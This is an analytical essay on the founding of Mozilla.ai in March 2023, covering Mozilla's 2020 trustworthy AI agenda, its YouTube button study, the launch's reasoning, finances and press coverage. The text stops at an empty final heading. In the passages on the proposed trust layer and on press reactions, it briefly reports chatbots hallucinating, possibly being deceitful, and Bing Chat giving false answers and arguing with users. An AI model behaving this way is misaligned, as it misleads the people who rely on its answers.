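# The founding of Mozilla.ai and its March 2023 launch with $30 million from Mozilla

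## Mozilla before the launch and its 2020 agenda for trustworthy AI

On 22 March 2023 Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, announced Mozilla.ai, a company that started with $30 million from Mozilla. In a *Fortune* article the same day, Surman (2023) described it as both a startup and a community that would help build an open-source, trustworthy AI stack. A stack is the set of software layers, from models to developer tools, that people use to build an AI product, and open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share. The first tools would be built on top of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These models power chatbots and much of generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images or other content.

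When Mozilla.ai launched in March 2023, Mozilla had been working on AI for more than four years. Much of the language it used at the launch came from a white paper it had published in December 2020.

### Mozilla and its companies

Netscape, the maker of a leading early web browser, set up the Mozilla Organization in February 1998 to coordinate open development of its code. AOL, Netscape's parent, later scaled back its support. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit based in California, took over the project in July 2003, with $2 million from AOL spread over two years. Version 1.0 of the Firefox browser was released in 2004.

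The Foundation owns companies that, unlike the Foundation, pay tax and have more commercial freedom. Mozilla Corporation, founded in 2005, makes Firefox and earns most of Mozilla's income, mainly from search engines that pay for a place in the browser. MZLA Technologies Corporation has managed the Thunderbird email program since 2020. The Foundation's own staff do what Mozilla calls movement building: fellowships, grants, research, advocacy campaigns and the annual Mozilla Festival.

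All of Mozilla's organizations work under the Mozilla Manifesto, a list of ten principles for the internet. The third, from 2007, is that the internet "must enrich the lives of individual human beings". Mozilla's later goal for AI uses nearly the same wording, with AI in place of the internet.

### How Mozilla chose AI

AI was one of several priorities the Mozilla Foundation considered. In the third quarter of 2018, staff began drafting between five and ten "impact statements", or possible goals for the next few years, according to Mozilla's public archive of the decision. Surman said in March 2019 that the alternatives included a more ethical advertising economy, online harassment and the rush to biometrics. After sessions at the Mozilla Festival and a board meeting in November 2018, the team chose "better machine decision making". Mozilla planned to devote about 60% of its movement-building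 programme resources to the goal. Surman later gave the yearly movement-building budget as more than $20 million, which would mean roughly $12 million a year for the agenda if both figures refer to the same budget.

Surman spent 2019 narrowing the broad goal of "better machine decision making" on his blog. In April, after talks with nearly 100 experts and activists, he wrote that he was "90% decided" on focusing on consumer technology. Groups such as AI Now in the United States and AlgorithmWatch in Europe already dealt with police, military and government uses, and he thought Mozilla would add little by taking a lead there. The board agreed on the long-term focus in July. By August, Mozilla had replaced the old phrase with "trustworthy AI" and reduced the aim to two things: people in control of the AI they use, and real penalties for companies when AI causes harm.

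On 14 May 2020 Surman published version 0.9 of a white paper and invited criticism until September. The title of his Mozilla post, *Request for comment*, referred to the procedure internet engineers have long used to agree on technical standards. Replies came from digital rights groups in Poland, civil rights activists in the United States and European policymakers, among others. According to Mozilla, the replies led it to define "AI" and "consumer technology" more precisely and to give racial justice more prominence. The final version, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, by Becca Ricks and Mark Surman, appeared on 15 December 2020. Surman called it an action plan rather than a traditional piece of research.

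### What the white paper proposed

Mozilla took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group that advised the European Union, and defined it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. It defined "AI" very broadly, to include everything from simple automation to complex machine learning, as well as the people who maintain the systems. Mozilla narrowed the agenda by limiting it to consumer technology, which covered social media, search engines, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices, online shops, and lending and hiring platforms. Chatbots are not on that list, since ChatGPT was still two years away. Ricks and Surman based the limit partly on the division of labour with other groups. They also argued that technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them for more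 serious purposes, so pressure on consumer uses may influence government ones.

Mozilla's *Executive Summary* of the paper sets out seven challenges (Surman's blog post on the release speaks of eight):

- monopoly and centralisation
- data privacy and governance
- bias and discrimination
- accountability and transparency
- industry norms, above all the habit of building and releasing quickly
- the exploitation of workers and the environment
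- safety and security

The item on monopoly matters most for what came later. Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), the Foundation's library entry for the paper, states that only "a handful of tech giants" have the resources to build AI and that this holds back innovation and competition.

Ricks and Surman responded with a theory of change, a written map of how an organisation's actions lead, through intermediate results, to its long-term goal. Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* gives that goal as a world of AI in which "consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings". The goal is supported by two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means that designers build AI around the user's control, privacy and well-being. Accountability means that companies are held responsible when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe.

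Agency is built into a product's design before anything goes wrong, while accountability protects against the harms and bad actors that good design will not prevent. In a recommendation system, which chooses the videos, posts or products a user sees next, agency would require a button that actually stops unwanted videos, and accountability would mean that someone outside the company can check whether the button works and that the company faces consequences if it does not. Both are needed because design guidelines will not persuade a company that does not want to give users control, and penalties alone come after the harm is done.

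From the principles follow four medium-term outcomes:

1. People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy guidelines and technologies in their work.
2. Early adopters increasingly take up trustworthy AI products and services.
3. Consumers choose trustworthy products where they exist and demand them where they do not.
4. Governments and courts use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy.

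These goals have shorter-term sub-goals, three of which cover areas where Mozilla.ai would later work. Ricks and Surman wanted more investment in trustworthy AI products, as well as new technologies and ways of governing data that other developers could build on. They also wanted entrepreneurs and investors to back alternatives to the usual business models of consumer technology. They did not assign any of this to Mozilla alone, and wrote that no single organisation could achieve the full set of goals.

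A weakness of the four outcomes is that they don't specify how to measure progress. Two use the word "increasingly," and none includes a number or a date, although Mozilla had said in 2019 that it wanted a goal with markers and milestones that would let everyone see progress.

### The Microsoft precedent

Ricks and Surman used Mozilla's own history to argue that a nonprofit and its allies could change an industry of this size. In the early 2000s, on their account, several groups together took control of the web away from Microsoft. Regulators restricted Microsoft's use of Windows to secure a monopoly for its browser, Internet Explorer. Open-source developers built Firefox, which revived web standards, the shared rules that let any browser display any page. Web developers followed those standards, so applications such as Gmail and Facebook ran on every kind of computer. Users adopted the new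 browsers and applications in large numbers. The paper's four outcomes for AI follow this pattern quite closely, with one each for builders, products, consumers and the law. In the paper's conclusion, Mozilla cited the shift from Windows to the web as evidence that such a change can happen, and the spread of encryption and of data protection laws as signs that another had begun.

The comparison applies only partly to AI, and the paper already lists the main obstacle among its challenges. A browser is expensive to write but almost free to copy, and it runs on the user's own machine. Mozilla also started with code that Netscape had paid for. A large AI model needs more computing power and data than volunteers can assemble, and each use requires additional computing power.

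Firefox could also compete because it opened the same pages as Internet Explorer. A better recommender for YouTube is of little use to outsiders, because YouTube holds the videos, the viewing records and the page where the recommendations appear. Chatbots are closer to browsers, since a user can put the same question to a different one. The Firefox precedent therefore probably fits generative AI, which few consumers had encountered in 2020, better than it fits the systems Mozilla was campaigning about then.

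Open-weight models make AI development cheaper for small organisations, because anyone can download the finished model and build on it without paying for its training. Their makers may still withhold the training data and code. A small organisation that uses these models also depends on a richer company continuing to release them, much as Mozilla depended on Netscape in 1998.

The paper cites Gmail and Facebook as examples of the open web's success, but they belong to two of the companies that Surman had listed in April 2019 as the leading players in consumer AI, whose power he said called for a higher bar. Open standards broke one company's hold on the web but did not stop others from growing just as large on top of it. In a 2024 review of the paper's agenda, Mozilla wrote that AI had grown "more centralized, powerful, and pervasive" since 2020.

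### Work under the agenda to 2022

Much of the early work was grants and campaigns. Mozilla, with partners including the philanthropic funder Omidyar, gave $3.5 million to professors who brought ethics into computer science courses. It spent a further $2 million on fellowships and awards in 2019. It also published a buyer's guide to the privacy of smart gadgets and pressed Facebook to open up its data on political advertising.

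The most substantial research concerned YouTube. People who had told Mozilla about their experiences in 2019 and 2021 complained that unwanted videos kept coming back whatever they clicked. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested this complaint with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the methods chapter, describes six randomly assigned groups. In four of them, the button secretly sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. The button did nothing for a control group, and the sixth group saw no button.

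Between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022 the extension gathered 567,880,195 recommendations from 22,722 volunteers, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Any later recommendation that resembled a rejected video counted as "bad". Research assistants judged the resemblance for 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated it for the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs.

According to *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's public summary, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with a control group given a dummy button. Removing videos from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. DataEthics.eu reported that 39.3% of the volunteers surveyed felt the controls had made no difference.

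According to Mezha.Media, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied that the controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints and that the researchers had ignored how YouTube designed them. Ricks and McCrosky had already conceded part of this, writing that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole subject permanently. A viewer who rejects one video about a medical mishap may be tired of that video or of all such videos, and a click on the button does not show which.

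An independent test gave a different ranking. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had simulated users each watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or atheist polemics, and then repeatedly apply a single remedy. "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's figures, worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No remedy significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

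Differences in method may explain why these results differ. The simulated users only clicked the controls, and did so persistently, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual and may well have watched more videos of the kind they had rejected or pressed YouTube's own buttons too. Liu and colleagues raised both possibilities as confounds, but granted that a field experiment with real people was more realistic than theirs. Mozilla also recorded recommendations in the sidebar, where Liu and colleagues found almost no effect. Together, the results suggest that the controls can clear unwanted videos from a homepage if someone uses them persistently, but do little in ordinary use. Of the 300 American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" control existed.

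The study fit Mozilla's agenda because it sought to hold YouTube accountable for the agency it gave users. It also showed the limits of what an outside critic can do, since Mozilla could measure how well the buttons worked but could only petition YouTube to improve them.

Mozilla also turned to investment. On 2 November 2022 the Foundation announced Mozilla Ventures, a venture capital fund for young companies whose products advance the values of the Manifesto. The fund's *Mozilla launches first-of-its-kind venture fund to fuel responsible tech companies, products* (2022) put its initial size at $35 million and named Mohamed Nanabhay, a former Foundation board member, as its head. Time noted that this was small compared with the giants of Silicon Valley, and that Mozilla believed founders with such projects often failed early on when they sought funding. AI was one of the fund's three themes,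 along with privacy and the decentralisation of digital power. Of the first three investments, only Secure AI Labs, which protects patient data in medical research, was plainly an AI company. Block Party shielded people from harassment on social media, and heylogin managed passwords for businesses.

With a fund of this kind, others choose what to build. Mozilla had already decided in mid-2022 to start its own AI company.

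## The announcement of 22 March 2023: reasons, mission and first projects

Mozilla announced the company eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Surman wrote the launch post on Mozilla's blog and co-wrote the *Fortune* commentary with Moez Draief, the computer scientist who was about to become Mozilla.ai's managing director. The two also answered questions from TechCrunch by email. In the post, Mozilla (2023) compared the public's sudden interest in AI to the interest in Netscape in 1994 and the iPhone in 2007. It added that two decades of social media and smartphones had left people wary of what might go wrong.

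### The argument for a new company

Across these texts Surman and Draief made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI is spreading faster than anyone is building safeguards for it.
2. The large cloud companies are using it to tighten their control of the industry.
3. Mozilla has waited about five years for companies with more AI expertise to build trustworthy tools, and they have not done so.
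4. Mozilla should therefore build the tools itself, together with others who share its aims.

In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) supported the claim about speed by pointing to GPT-4, which companies were already adding to search engines and apps that reach billions of people. They gave less evidence that safeguards were missing. They asked whether the new AI was biased, whether it would hurt people and whether someone would use its convincing lies as a weapon, but they described no case of harm and cited no measurements. Of the sources linked in Mozilla's launch post, only the YouTube study contains measurements, and it concerns recommendation systems and predates ChatGPT.

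Surman made a somewhat better argument a week later, in ITPro's *Inside Mozilla's mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*. He said OpenAI was honest about the risks, yet it and Microsoft were still "rushing stuff out". A developer's own admission is decent evidence that a risk is real. But the warning ITPro reported from OpenAI's chief executive was about lost jobs, which a tool that checks a chatbot's answers does nothing to prevent.

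The claim about consolidation is stronger. Surman and Draief wrote that the big platforms had supplied the computing power, and much of the money, behind most of the new models. They gave no figures, but the investments were public, and *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) later named OpenAI and Anthropic as the main recipients. Surman and Draief also predicted that changing course would be "nearly impossible" if the cloud companies locked up the infrastructure that startups need. The next year's evidence was mixed. By February 2024, according to Surman and colleagues, leading AI companies had stopped publishing papers and were selling access to their models instead. In the same period, other developers had released many open models, including Llama, Falcon and Mistral.

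Surman's complaint that the rest of the industry had not acted is too broad, as the Mozilla Foundation's own white paper shows. Its chapter *Building New Tech and Products* credits Google researchers with federated learning, a way to train a model on people's own devices without collecting their data in one place. It describes differential privacy, a statistical method that hides individuals in a dataset, as the longtime foundation of Apple's machine learning. Facebook, Twitter and Google had also opened archives of political advertising, though only under pressure from campaigners and policymakers. The complaint is more accurate about tools that let users check or steer what an AI system shows them, which Mozilla.ai proposed to build.

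The least supported part of the argument is that other companies' failure called for a Mozilla startup. The absence of other builders does not show that a small newcomer can build something, or that developers want it. Surman told ITPro there was "a real gap in the market" for an independent party that helps people manage the risks of AI, but neither he nor Draief pointed to a customer, a survey or a way of earning money.

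### How Mozilla reached the decision

Mozilla had been more tentative with its own board. In slides for a July 2022 meeting, Mozilla (2022) summarised conversations with nearly 30 AI experts. All had encouraged it to enter the field, and most had pressed it to find a practical starting point. The experts often said that companies lacked ways to build trustworthiness into AI when deploying it in products. Mozilla told the board that there "may be" an entry point and a market there.

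Mozilla had committed itself to Mozilla.ai in some form by January 2022, although Surman told TechCrunch that it decided to act in the middle of that year. According to an October 2022 presentation, the plan dated from October 2021 and included hiring a head for an "AI institute" and announcing it publicly (Mozilla, 2022). In April 2022, the Mozilla Foundation told its board that the organisations had agreed on a start-up budget in January, that staff had heard about Mozilla.ai in late March, and that the search for a chief executive had begun (Mozilla Foundation, 2022). The Foundation's *Board* page has listed public copies of such presentations since September 2020. Surman may have been thinking of the summer of 2022, when the plan took a more definite shape.

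The earlier date means that the generative AI boom cannot explain why Mozilla started the company, although it probably explains much of what the company set out to build first. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and none of the slides from April, July and October mentions chatbots or generative AI. The projects under discussion in April were in auditing and privacy.

The slides also contain motives that Surman and Draief did not mention in public. Mozilla described the goal as a home for open-source AI tools and datasets that would "attract talent and grow our influence". The launch was also part of a publicity campaign for Mozilla's 25th anniversary, which Mozilla planned partly because few people knew it for anything except Firefox. Mozilla had scheduled the launch for January 2023, but it took place two months later. These motives are compatible with the public ones, since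 an organisation needs some standing in an industry to change it. They also help explain why Mozilla wanted a company under its own name instead of funding more fellowships.

### What the company was for

Mozilla.ai aimed to make trustworthy AI products easy to develop. Surman and Draief imagined an open-source toolkit from which developers, artists and companies could take AI that was "trustworthy by default". Developers build most applications from ready-made parts and tend to keep the default settings. If the easiest part to use includes checks on its output or explanations of its decisions, the finished application will have them too, even if its developer never thought about trust.

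Mozilla wanted a community as well as a company to build the toolkit. Its launch post offered founders, developers, scientists and product managers a place to gather "outside big tech and academia". Surman did not explain why, but the reason was presumably that large companies answer to shareholders and universities seldom maintain software that thousands of businesses depend on. He wrote that Mozilla had met "literally thousands" of people who already took the approach he wanted, but did not say how many of them would contribute code.

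In the TechCrunch interviews, Surman and Draief said they hoped industry would adopt the resulting stack as it had adopted Linux and Apache. Linux is the operating system on most of the world's servers, and Apache is a program that sends web pages to browsers. Businesses adopted them because they were free and reliable and could be modified, and many paid their own engineers to improve them.

Linux is a different precedent from Firefox, the one in the title of the *Fortune* piece. People chose Firefox by name, whereas hardly anyone who visits a website knows or cares that it runs on Linux. Linux is the better model for Mozilla.ai, because a toolkit for developers does not need a famous brand or hundreds of millions of users. But it is less suited to the complaint about consolidation, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Linux on a huge scale in their clouds, and its success did not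 stop them from dominating that market. Mozilla.ai could in principle write a stack that everyone uses and still leave the same few companies in control of the computers it runs on.

Surman and Draief did address that problem, but mostly by proposing work for others to do. They proposed that Western governments pay for research clouds where startups and nonprofits could work on the same scale as the big platforms. They imagined a cheap, low-carbon hosting service that a network of small companies or a cooperative of developers might own. They also described a personal AI, run by a trusted third party, that would deal with shops, social networks and government offices for its owner. This resembles the data trust in the 2020 white paper, an independent body with a legal duty to its members that would hold their data and negotiate its use with companies. The dominant AI companies would have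 "only a small part" in all this. In the commentary, Surman and Draief named only one first task for Mozilla.ai itself, a "trust layer" over large language models.

### The first projects

Mozilla named two areas of work in the launch post: tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that do not misinform people or harm their well-being. Surman and Draief told TechCrunch that they wanted people to be able to question the sources behind a chatbot's answer. In *Fortune*, they wrote that Mozilla had begun working with unnamed researchers on algorithms that help people notice when an AI is "hallucinating or being deceitful". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If the research succeeded, developers could build the results into apps alongside systems such as ChatGPT.

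The trust layer would presumably have combined these tools. Surman and Draief published no design for it, so the following is only an illustration of how one might work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how the Mozilla Foundation began. The chatbot answers that the Foundation took over the Mozilla project in July 2003 with $2 million from Microsoft. Before the user sees this answer, the trust layer would:

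1. split it into separate claims about the date, the amount and the donor
2. search for sources on each claim
3. find that the sources confirm the date and the amount but name AOL as the donor
4. display the answer with a warning on "Microsoft" and a link to the source that contradicts it.

Software like this needs only the text that a model produces, so a small company could build it for GPT-4 without access to the model's inner workings, which OpenAI keeps private. The software's weak point is the search. When no source covers a claim, the layer can do little more than mark it as unchecked, and when the sources are wrong, it will repeat their mistake. If a second language model does the splitting and comparing, that model can hallucinate as well.

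Deceit is harder to detect. The layer would catch a false claim whatever its cause, but an answer can mislead by leaving things out even if every claim in it passes. To show that a model was being deceitful, researchers would probably need evidence of what it had represented as true before it answered, which a comparison with outside sources does not provide.

The trust layer was also in tension with the independence that Mozilla wanted, because a layer that works well makes a closed model from OpenAI or Google more useful and easier to sell. The 2020 white paper had already described this problem with the ready-made models that smaller companies got from Google or IBM. The Mozilla Foundation wrote that improving the most popular models would spread trustworthy AI quickly, but that it "risks further legitimizing the power of dominant tech players". The launch texts contain no answer to this.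 Mozilla.ai could have reduced the problem by building its layer for open models first, but in March 2023 those were well behind GPT-4.

The plan for recommendation systems was closer to Mozilla's earlier work. Most commercial feeds rank items by how likely a user is to click, watch or reply. Surman and Draief wanted feeds "optimized for user input and control", and told TechCrunch that such a system might serve one person's needs or a community's goals. In *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI* (Matsakis, 2023), an interview from that May, Surman gave the simplest case, a viewer who tells YouTube that he does not want to see anything violent. A steerable system would lower the rank of items it classed as violent, even if it predicted many clicks for them. A community could set a similar rule, perhaps one that favours local news.

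Mozilla.ai could not install such a system on YouTube. Surman and Draief expected developers of other apps to adopt the ready-made tools, and mentioned engineers who had left comfortable jobs at big platforms to work on the idea. The tools would help people who use new or small services, but the billions of users Surman worried about in the launch post would keep their existing feeds.

The only deadline Surman and Draief mentioned to TechCrunch was to ship some code in 2023. In the launch post, Mozilla promised only more information "in the coming months" and further initiatives, partners and events later in the year.

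### What was new compared with 2020

The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Theory of Change* divides each of the white paper's four goals into four shorter-term outcomes. The first projects match outcomes 2.1 and 2.2, both under the heading of new technology and products.

| First project | Outcome from 2020 | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a chatbot's sources | 2.2: transparency as a product feature | Well. The white paper praised products that explain their output, such as Netflix's "Because you watched" labels. |
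| Detecting false or deceptive output | 2.1: building blocks for developers | Loosely. The building blocks of 2020 were mainly for privacy, data and better pre-trained models. |
| Trust layer over language models | 2.1 and 2.2 | Well in form, but the subject is new. |
| Steerable recommendation systems | 2.2: transparency, including user control | Well. The white paper asked for more user control over what an algorithm produces. |

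Neither the launch post nor the *Fortune* commentary mentions privacy, which is the most surprising omission. Privacy was central to the building blocks Mozilla wanted in 2020, when it said it would first invest in new ways of governing data. The July 2022 slides suggest a reason for the omission. Some experts had recommended starting with privacy technology, but after research with OpenDP, a Harvard project in that field, Mozilla told its board that it might be hard to stand out or create value there.

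Openness, however, became more important. In the launch post, Mozilla added transparency and openness to agency and accountability as core qualities of the AI it wanted. Transparency had previously been part of agency. Open-source datasets were among the building blocks in the 2020 white paper, but Surman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Mozilla had come to see open source and broad market access as "key ingredients" only after that paper.

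The bigger change was that Mozilla.ai would write software itself, whereas under the 2020 agenda Mozilla had mostly funded, studied or pressured other people. Mozilla had some experience of this kind from running Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech for training voice software. In 2020 the Mozilla Foundation credited the project with more than 250,000 contributors and 4,200 hours of recordings in 40 languages. But Common Voice was a single project inside a larger organisation, and Mozilla.ai was set up entirely to build.

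Mozilla also continued its older work. In April 2023, according to Mozilla (2024), it helped write a policy brief to urge European politicians not to leave generative AI out of the EU's AI Act. In June it started a team to investigate large platforms, beginning with TikTok. Accountability still depended on work like this, because a trust layer can record that a chatbot gave a false answer, but only a court, a regulator or an angry public can make the company behind it pay for the damage.

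Mozilla also changed its audience. In 2020 it had named mobilising consumers as an area where it could make a significant difference, but the launch post was an invitation to people who build software. This makes sense for a small company, because one developer who adopts a tool brings it to all the users of an app without having to persuade them. It also meant that Mozilla.ai could not rely on the people who already trusted Mozilla. Firefox users had no product to try in March 2023, and the developers Surman wanted to reach could already get a working model from OpenAI.

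## The $30 million, the company's ownership and the response of the press

### Legal form and first board

Mozilla.ai appears in Mozilla's accounts as MZL.AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2022 and 2023, it is a for-profit company that is wholly owned by the Foundation and operates independently. Like Mozilla Corporation and MZLA, it is a C corporation, a type of US company that pays tax on its own profits.

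As a C corporation, Mozilla.ai could sell shares to investors, give them to staff and set up further companies. This let it grow in ways that a project inside the Foundation could not, because a charity has no shares to sell. At the start the Foundation was in charge because, as sole shareholder, it chose the directors. *Financing an Open Internet*, by Mozilla's finance and operations chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, describes every Mozilla organisation as committed to the values of the Manifesto. If Mozilla.ai strayed from those values, the Foundation's main remedy would be to replace the board.

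Draief, the managing director, had worked on practical uses of AI for over a decade, as an academic at Imperial College London and the London School of Economics and as a chief scientist in industry. BigDATAwire's *Mozilla AI Launches with $30M to Build Trustworthy AI* (2023) named his industry employers as the consulting company Capgemini and the Chinese technology manufacturer Huawei.

The first board had three members: Surman as chair, the Harvard business professor Karim Lakhani, and Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI. Singh was also a director of the Foundation until May 2023, according to Intellispect's *Mozilla Foundation*, a summary of the Foundation's tax return. Two of the three held posts at the company's owner when it launched. Credo AI sells software that helps businesses manage the risks of AI, which is slightly at odds with Surman's claim that there was a gap in the market.

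Several reports got these roles wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla launches Mozilla.ai with $30M in funding to focus on ‘trustworthy AI’* (2023) credited the launch to Mozilla Corporation and called Surman the head of Mozilla.ai, although it correctly named the Foundation as the source of the money. BigDATAwire called Draief the managing director of Mozilla and gave him Surman's seat on the board. The note under Surman and Draief's *Fortune* commentary correctly lists Surman as chair of the board and Draief as incoming managing director.

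### What $30 million could buy

The $30 million was small by Mozilla's standards and tiny by the AI industry's. In the table, the figures for Mozilla as a whole come from its audited accounts, and the figure for the Foundation's own net assets comes from Intellispect. The figure for Microsoft's pledge to OpenAI comes from Virtualization Review's *Mozilla.ai Startup Debuts for 'Trustworthy AI'*.

| Yardstick | Amount | $30 million as a share |
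|---|---|---|
| Net assets of the Foundation and its companies, end of 2022 | $1,198 million | 2.5% |
| Their revenue and support, 2022 | $594 million | 5% |
| Their spending on software development, 2022 | $221 million | 14% |
| Net assets of the Foundation alone | $118 million | 25% |
| Microsoft's pledge to OpenAI | $10,000 million | 0.3% |

Mozilla's net assets grew by $144 million in 2022, an average of $30 million every two and a half months. In April 2023, five weeks after the launch, Mozilla bought Fakespot, a service that uses machine learning to spot fake reviews in online shops, for $27.4 million, slightly less than the $30 million it put into Mozilla.ai.

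Mozilla.ai did not propose to compete with Microsoft on large models, and $30 million would not have been enough to do so. Salaries are the main cost of software that checks a chatbot's answers, so a more useful measure is how many people the money could employ, and for how long. According to Intellispect, the Foundation spent about $18.1 million on pay, benefits and payroll taxes for 66 staff in 2023, or roughly $274,000 each. At that rate, a team of 25 would cost $6.8 million a year, and $30 million would last nearly four and a half years. If computing power, travel and other expenses added 50%, it would last just under three. AI engineers were expensive in 2023, so the actual time may well have been shorter.

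Three or four years is enough time to build a set of developer tools and find out whether anyone wants them, but it leaves little time for a second attempt if nobody does.

### How Mozilla supplied the money

In its launch post, Mozilla called the $30 million both a commitment and an initial investment, so it is unclear how quickly Mozilla.ai would receive the money. It is also hard to tell from the accounts, which treat the Foundation and its companies as a single business. If the Foundation paid $30 million for shares in Mozilla.ai, the payment would cancel out in the combined accounts because the money would stay within Mozilla. An expense is recorded only when Mozilla.ai pays someone outside Mozilla, and it is then combined with the rest of Mozilla's spending. This is presumably why the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 accounts, issued in September 2023, listed Fakespot among the events since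 the end of the year but not the investment in Mozilla.ai.

The Foundation reported only $3.8 million in grants to American organisations on its 2023 tax return, according to Intellispect, so it did not give Mozilla.ai $30 million as a grant that year. More likely it bought shares, perhaps in instalments, and the purchase would not count as an expense.

The money appears to have come from Firefox rather than donors. In Muhlheim and Plohman's diagram of Mozilla's finances, donations support the Foundation, while search and other revenue pays for Mozilla.ai. The Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants in 2023, and at that rate donors would have needed almost four years to give $30 million. The Foundation also reported $37.6 million of investment income that year, equal to more than 40% of the value of the securities on its balance sheet. An ordinary portfolio rarely earns such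 a high return, so part of the income was probably a dividend from one of the Foundation's companies.

The accounts also contain a hint of Mozilla.ai's early spending. The federal tax losses that Mozilla's companies could set against future profits rose from about $2.5 million at the end of 2022 to $10.5 million a year later. Mozilla Corporation and MZLA both owed federal tax for 2023, so some of the new losses probably belonged to Mozilla.ai, though Fakespot may have brought losses of its own. Tax losses are a poor measure of spending, but these would fit a small team in its first year.

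### What reporters and readers added

Much of the coverage repeated the launch post. For instance, Digitalisation World's *Mozilla invests $30M to launch Mozilla.ai and redefine the next era* reprinted Surman's remarks almost word for word. TechCrunch and ITPro interviewed him, and a few other reporters filled gaps in his argument.

SiliconANGLE gave several examples of harm from AI, while Surman and Draief had given none. Microsoft's Bing Chat had given users false answers and argued with them, people had used language models to write malware and phishing emails, and image generators had produced pornographic fakes of celebrities. A tool that checks answers against sources might catch Bing's false answers, but it would not prevent the malware or the fakes. SiliconANGLE also noted that AI developers were already building safeguards into their models, which Surman had played down.

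Computing's *Mozilla launches $30m startup for trustworthy AI* added evidence of consolidation, citing researchers from MIT and Virginia Tech who had found that industry was gaining influence over academic publications, leading models and benchmarks. The researchers warned policymakers that public-interest alternatives to important AI tools might become scarce. This evidence supports Surman's complaint better than anything he cited. Computing was less reliable on GPT-4. It reported that OpenAI had released no details of the model's training data, architecture or performance, but OpenAI had published many of its test scores.

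The press had little to report about Mozilla's plans. Pierce called the announcement "light on detail" in The Verge article *Mozilla is creating a startup to build more open and trustworthy AI* and had to infer what the company would make. Virtualization Review found almost nothing on the company's website. BigDATAwire reported the most concrete offer to developers, $50,000 for the best applications in a separate Mozilla competition called the Responsible AI Challenge.

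Readers criticized the launch more harshly than reporters did. *Mozilla Launches a New Startup Focused on 'Trustworthy' AI* drew 61 comments on Slashdot, a forum popular with programmers. Anonymous commenters are not a fair sample of developers, but they belong to the group whose help Mozilla wanted.

One reader asked what "trustworthy" meant. He understood transparency and openness, but wondered whether a truthful answer to a question about suicide would count as undermining the user's well-being. He also feared that "safer" would mean "infused with the biases of its creators", though he thought it would be progress if the creators stated their biases openly.

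Another commenter saw no reason to expect trustworthy AI from an organisation he did not trust. Someone replied that Mozilla's products were open source and that it welcomed outside contributors. This is a fair answer about the code, which anyone can read. But a tool that checks a chatbot's claims also depends on someone's judgement of which sources are reliable, and publishing the code does not make that judgement sound.

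### Firefox and Google's payments

One Slashdot reader dismissed the AI company as a passing fad and wrote, "We just want a good browser." Another joked that it would surely lift Firefox past 8% of the market.

Mozilla's accounts do not support the complaint that AI took money from Firefox. Mozilla's total spending on software development rose from $221 million in 2022 to $261 million in 2023, and Muhlheim and Plohman wrote that Mozilla Corporation put more into Firefox engineering in 2023. Mozilla's reserves were large enough to pay for both AI and Firefox. The launch may still have taken some of the Firefox managers' attention, which is harder to measure.

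Mozilla's leaders replied that AI was part of the browser's future. Surman told ITPro that Mozilla was looking at generative AI for Firefox, though at a more careful pace than the large companies. Mitchell Baker, then chief executive of Mozilla Corporation, said on a Verge podcast that disruption in the browser market was much more likely than six months earlier, and Pierce suggested that this could help Firefox win back users. These are good reasons for AI work inside Mozilla Corporation, but much weaker reasons for a separate company that makes tools for other people's apps.

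Mozilla's *Evolving Together* described the organisation's AI work as exploration alongside continued investment in Firefox and Thunderbird. Its *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025) said that about 80% of the roughly $650 million Mozilla planned to spend in 2026 would go to core products such as these, and about 20% to AI. The AI share, around $130 million, is more than four times the original investment in Mozilla.ai.

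The source of the money is a more serious difficulty. One customer provided 81% of Mozilla's revenue from contracts in 2022 and 85% in 2023. The Mozilla Foundation did not name the customer in its accounts, but it is almost certainly Google, the default search engine in Firefox. Both percentages equal about $475 million a year, so the customer's share grew because Mozilla's other contract revenue shrank. At that rate, $30 million is a little over three weeks of the customer's payments. Mozilla was founding a counterweight to Google and Microsoft with money that came largely from Google. It was also a customer of the cloud industry whose power it hoped to reduce. At the end of 2022 it had $59.8 million of hosting commitments, about twice what it promised Mozilla.ai.

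There is no sign that Google used its payments to influence Mozilla.ai. A fall in those payments was the more likely danger. Mozilla's net assets at the end of 2022 could have covered nearly three years of spending at that year's level, so the first $30 million was fairly safe. A larger second investment would have been much harder to justify if search revenue had dropped. Muhlheim and Plohman acknowledged a possible loss of Firefox revenue and presented new businesses as the remedy, but they also described Mozilla.ai as "pre-revenue", so for the time being it increased Mozilla's need for search revenue.

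### Whether voluntary tools can change an industry

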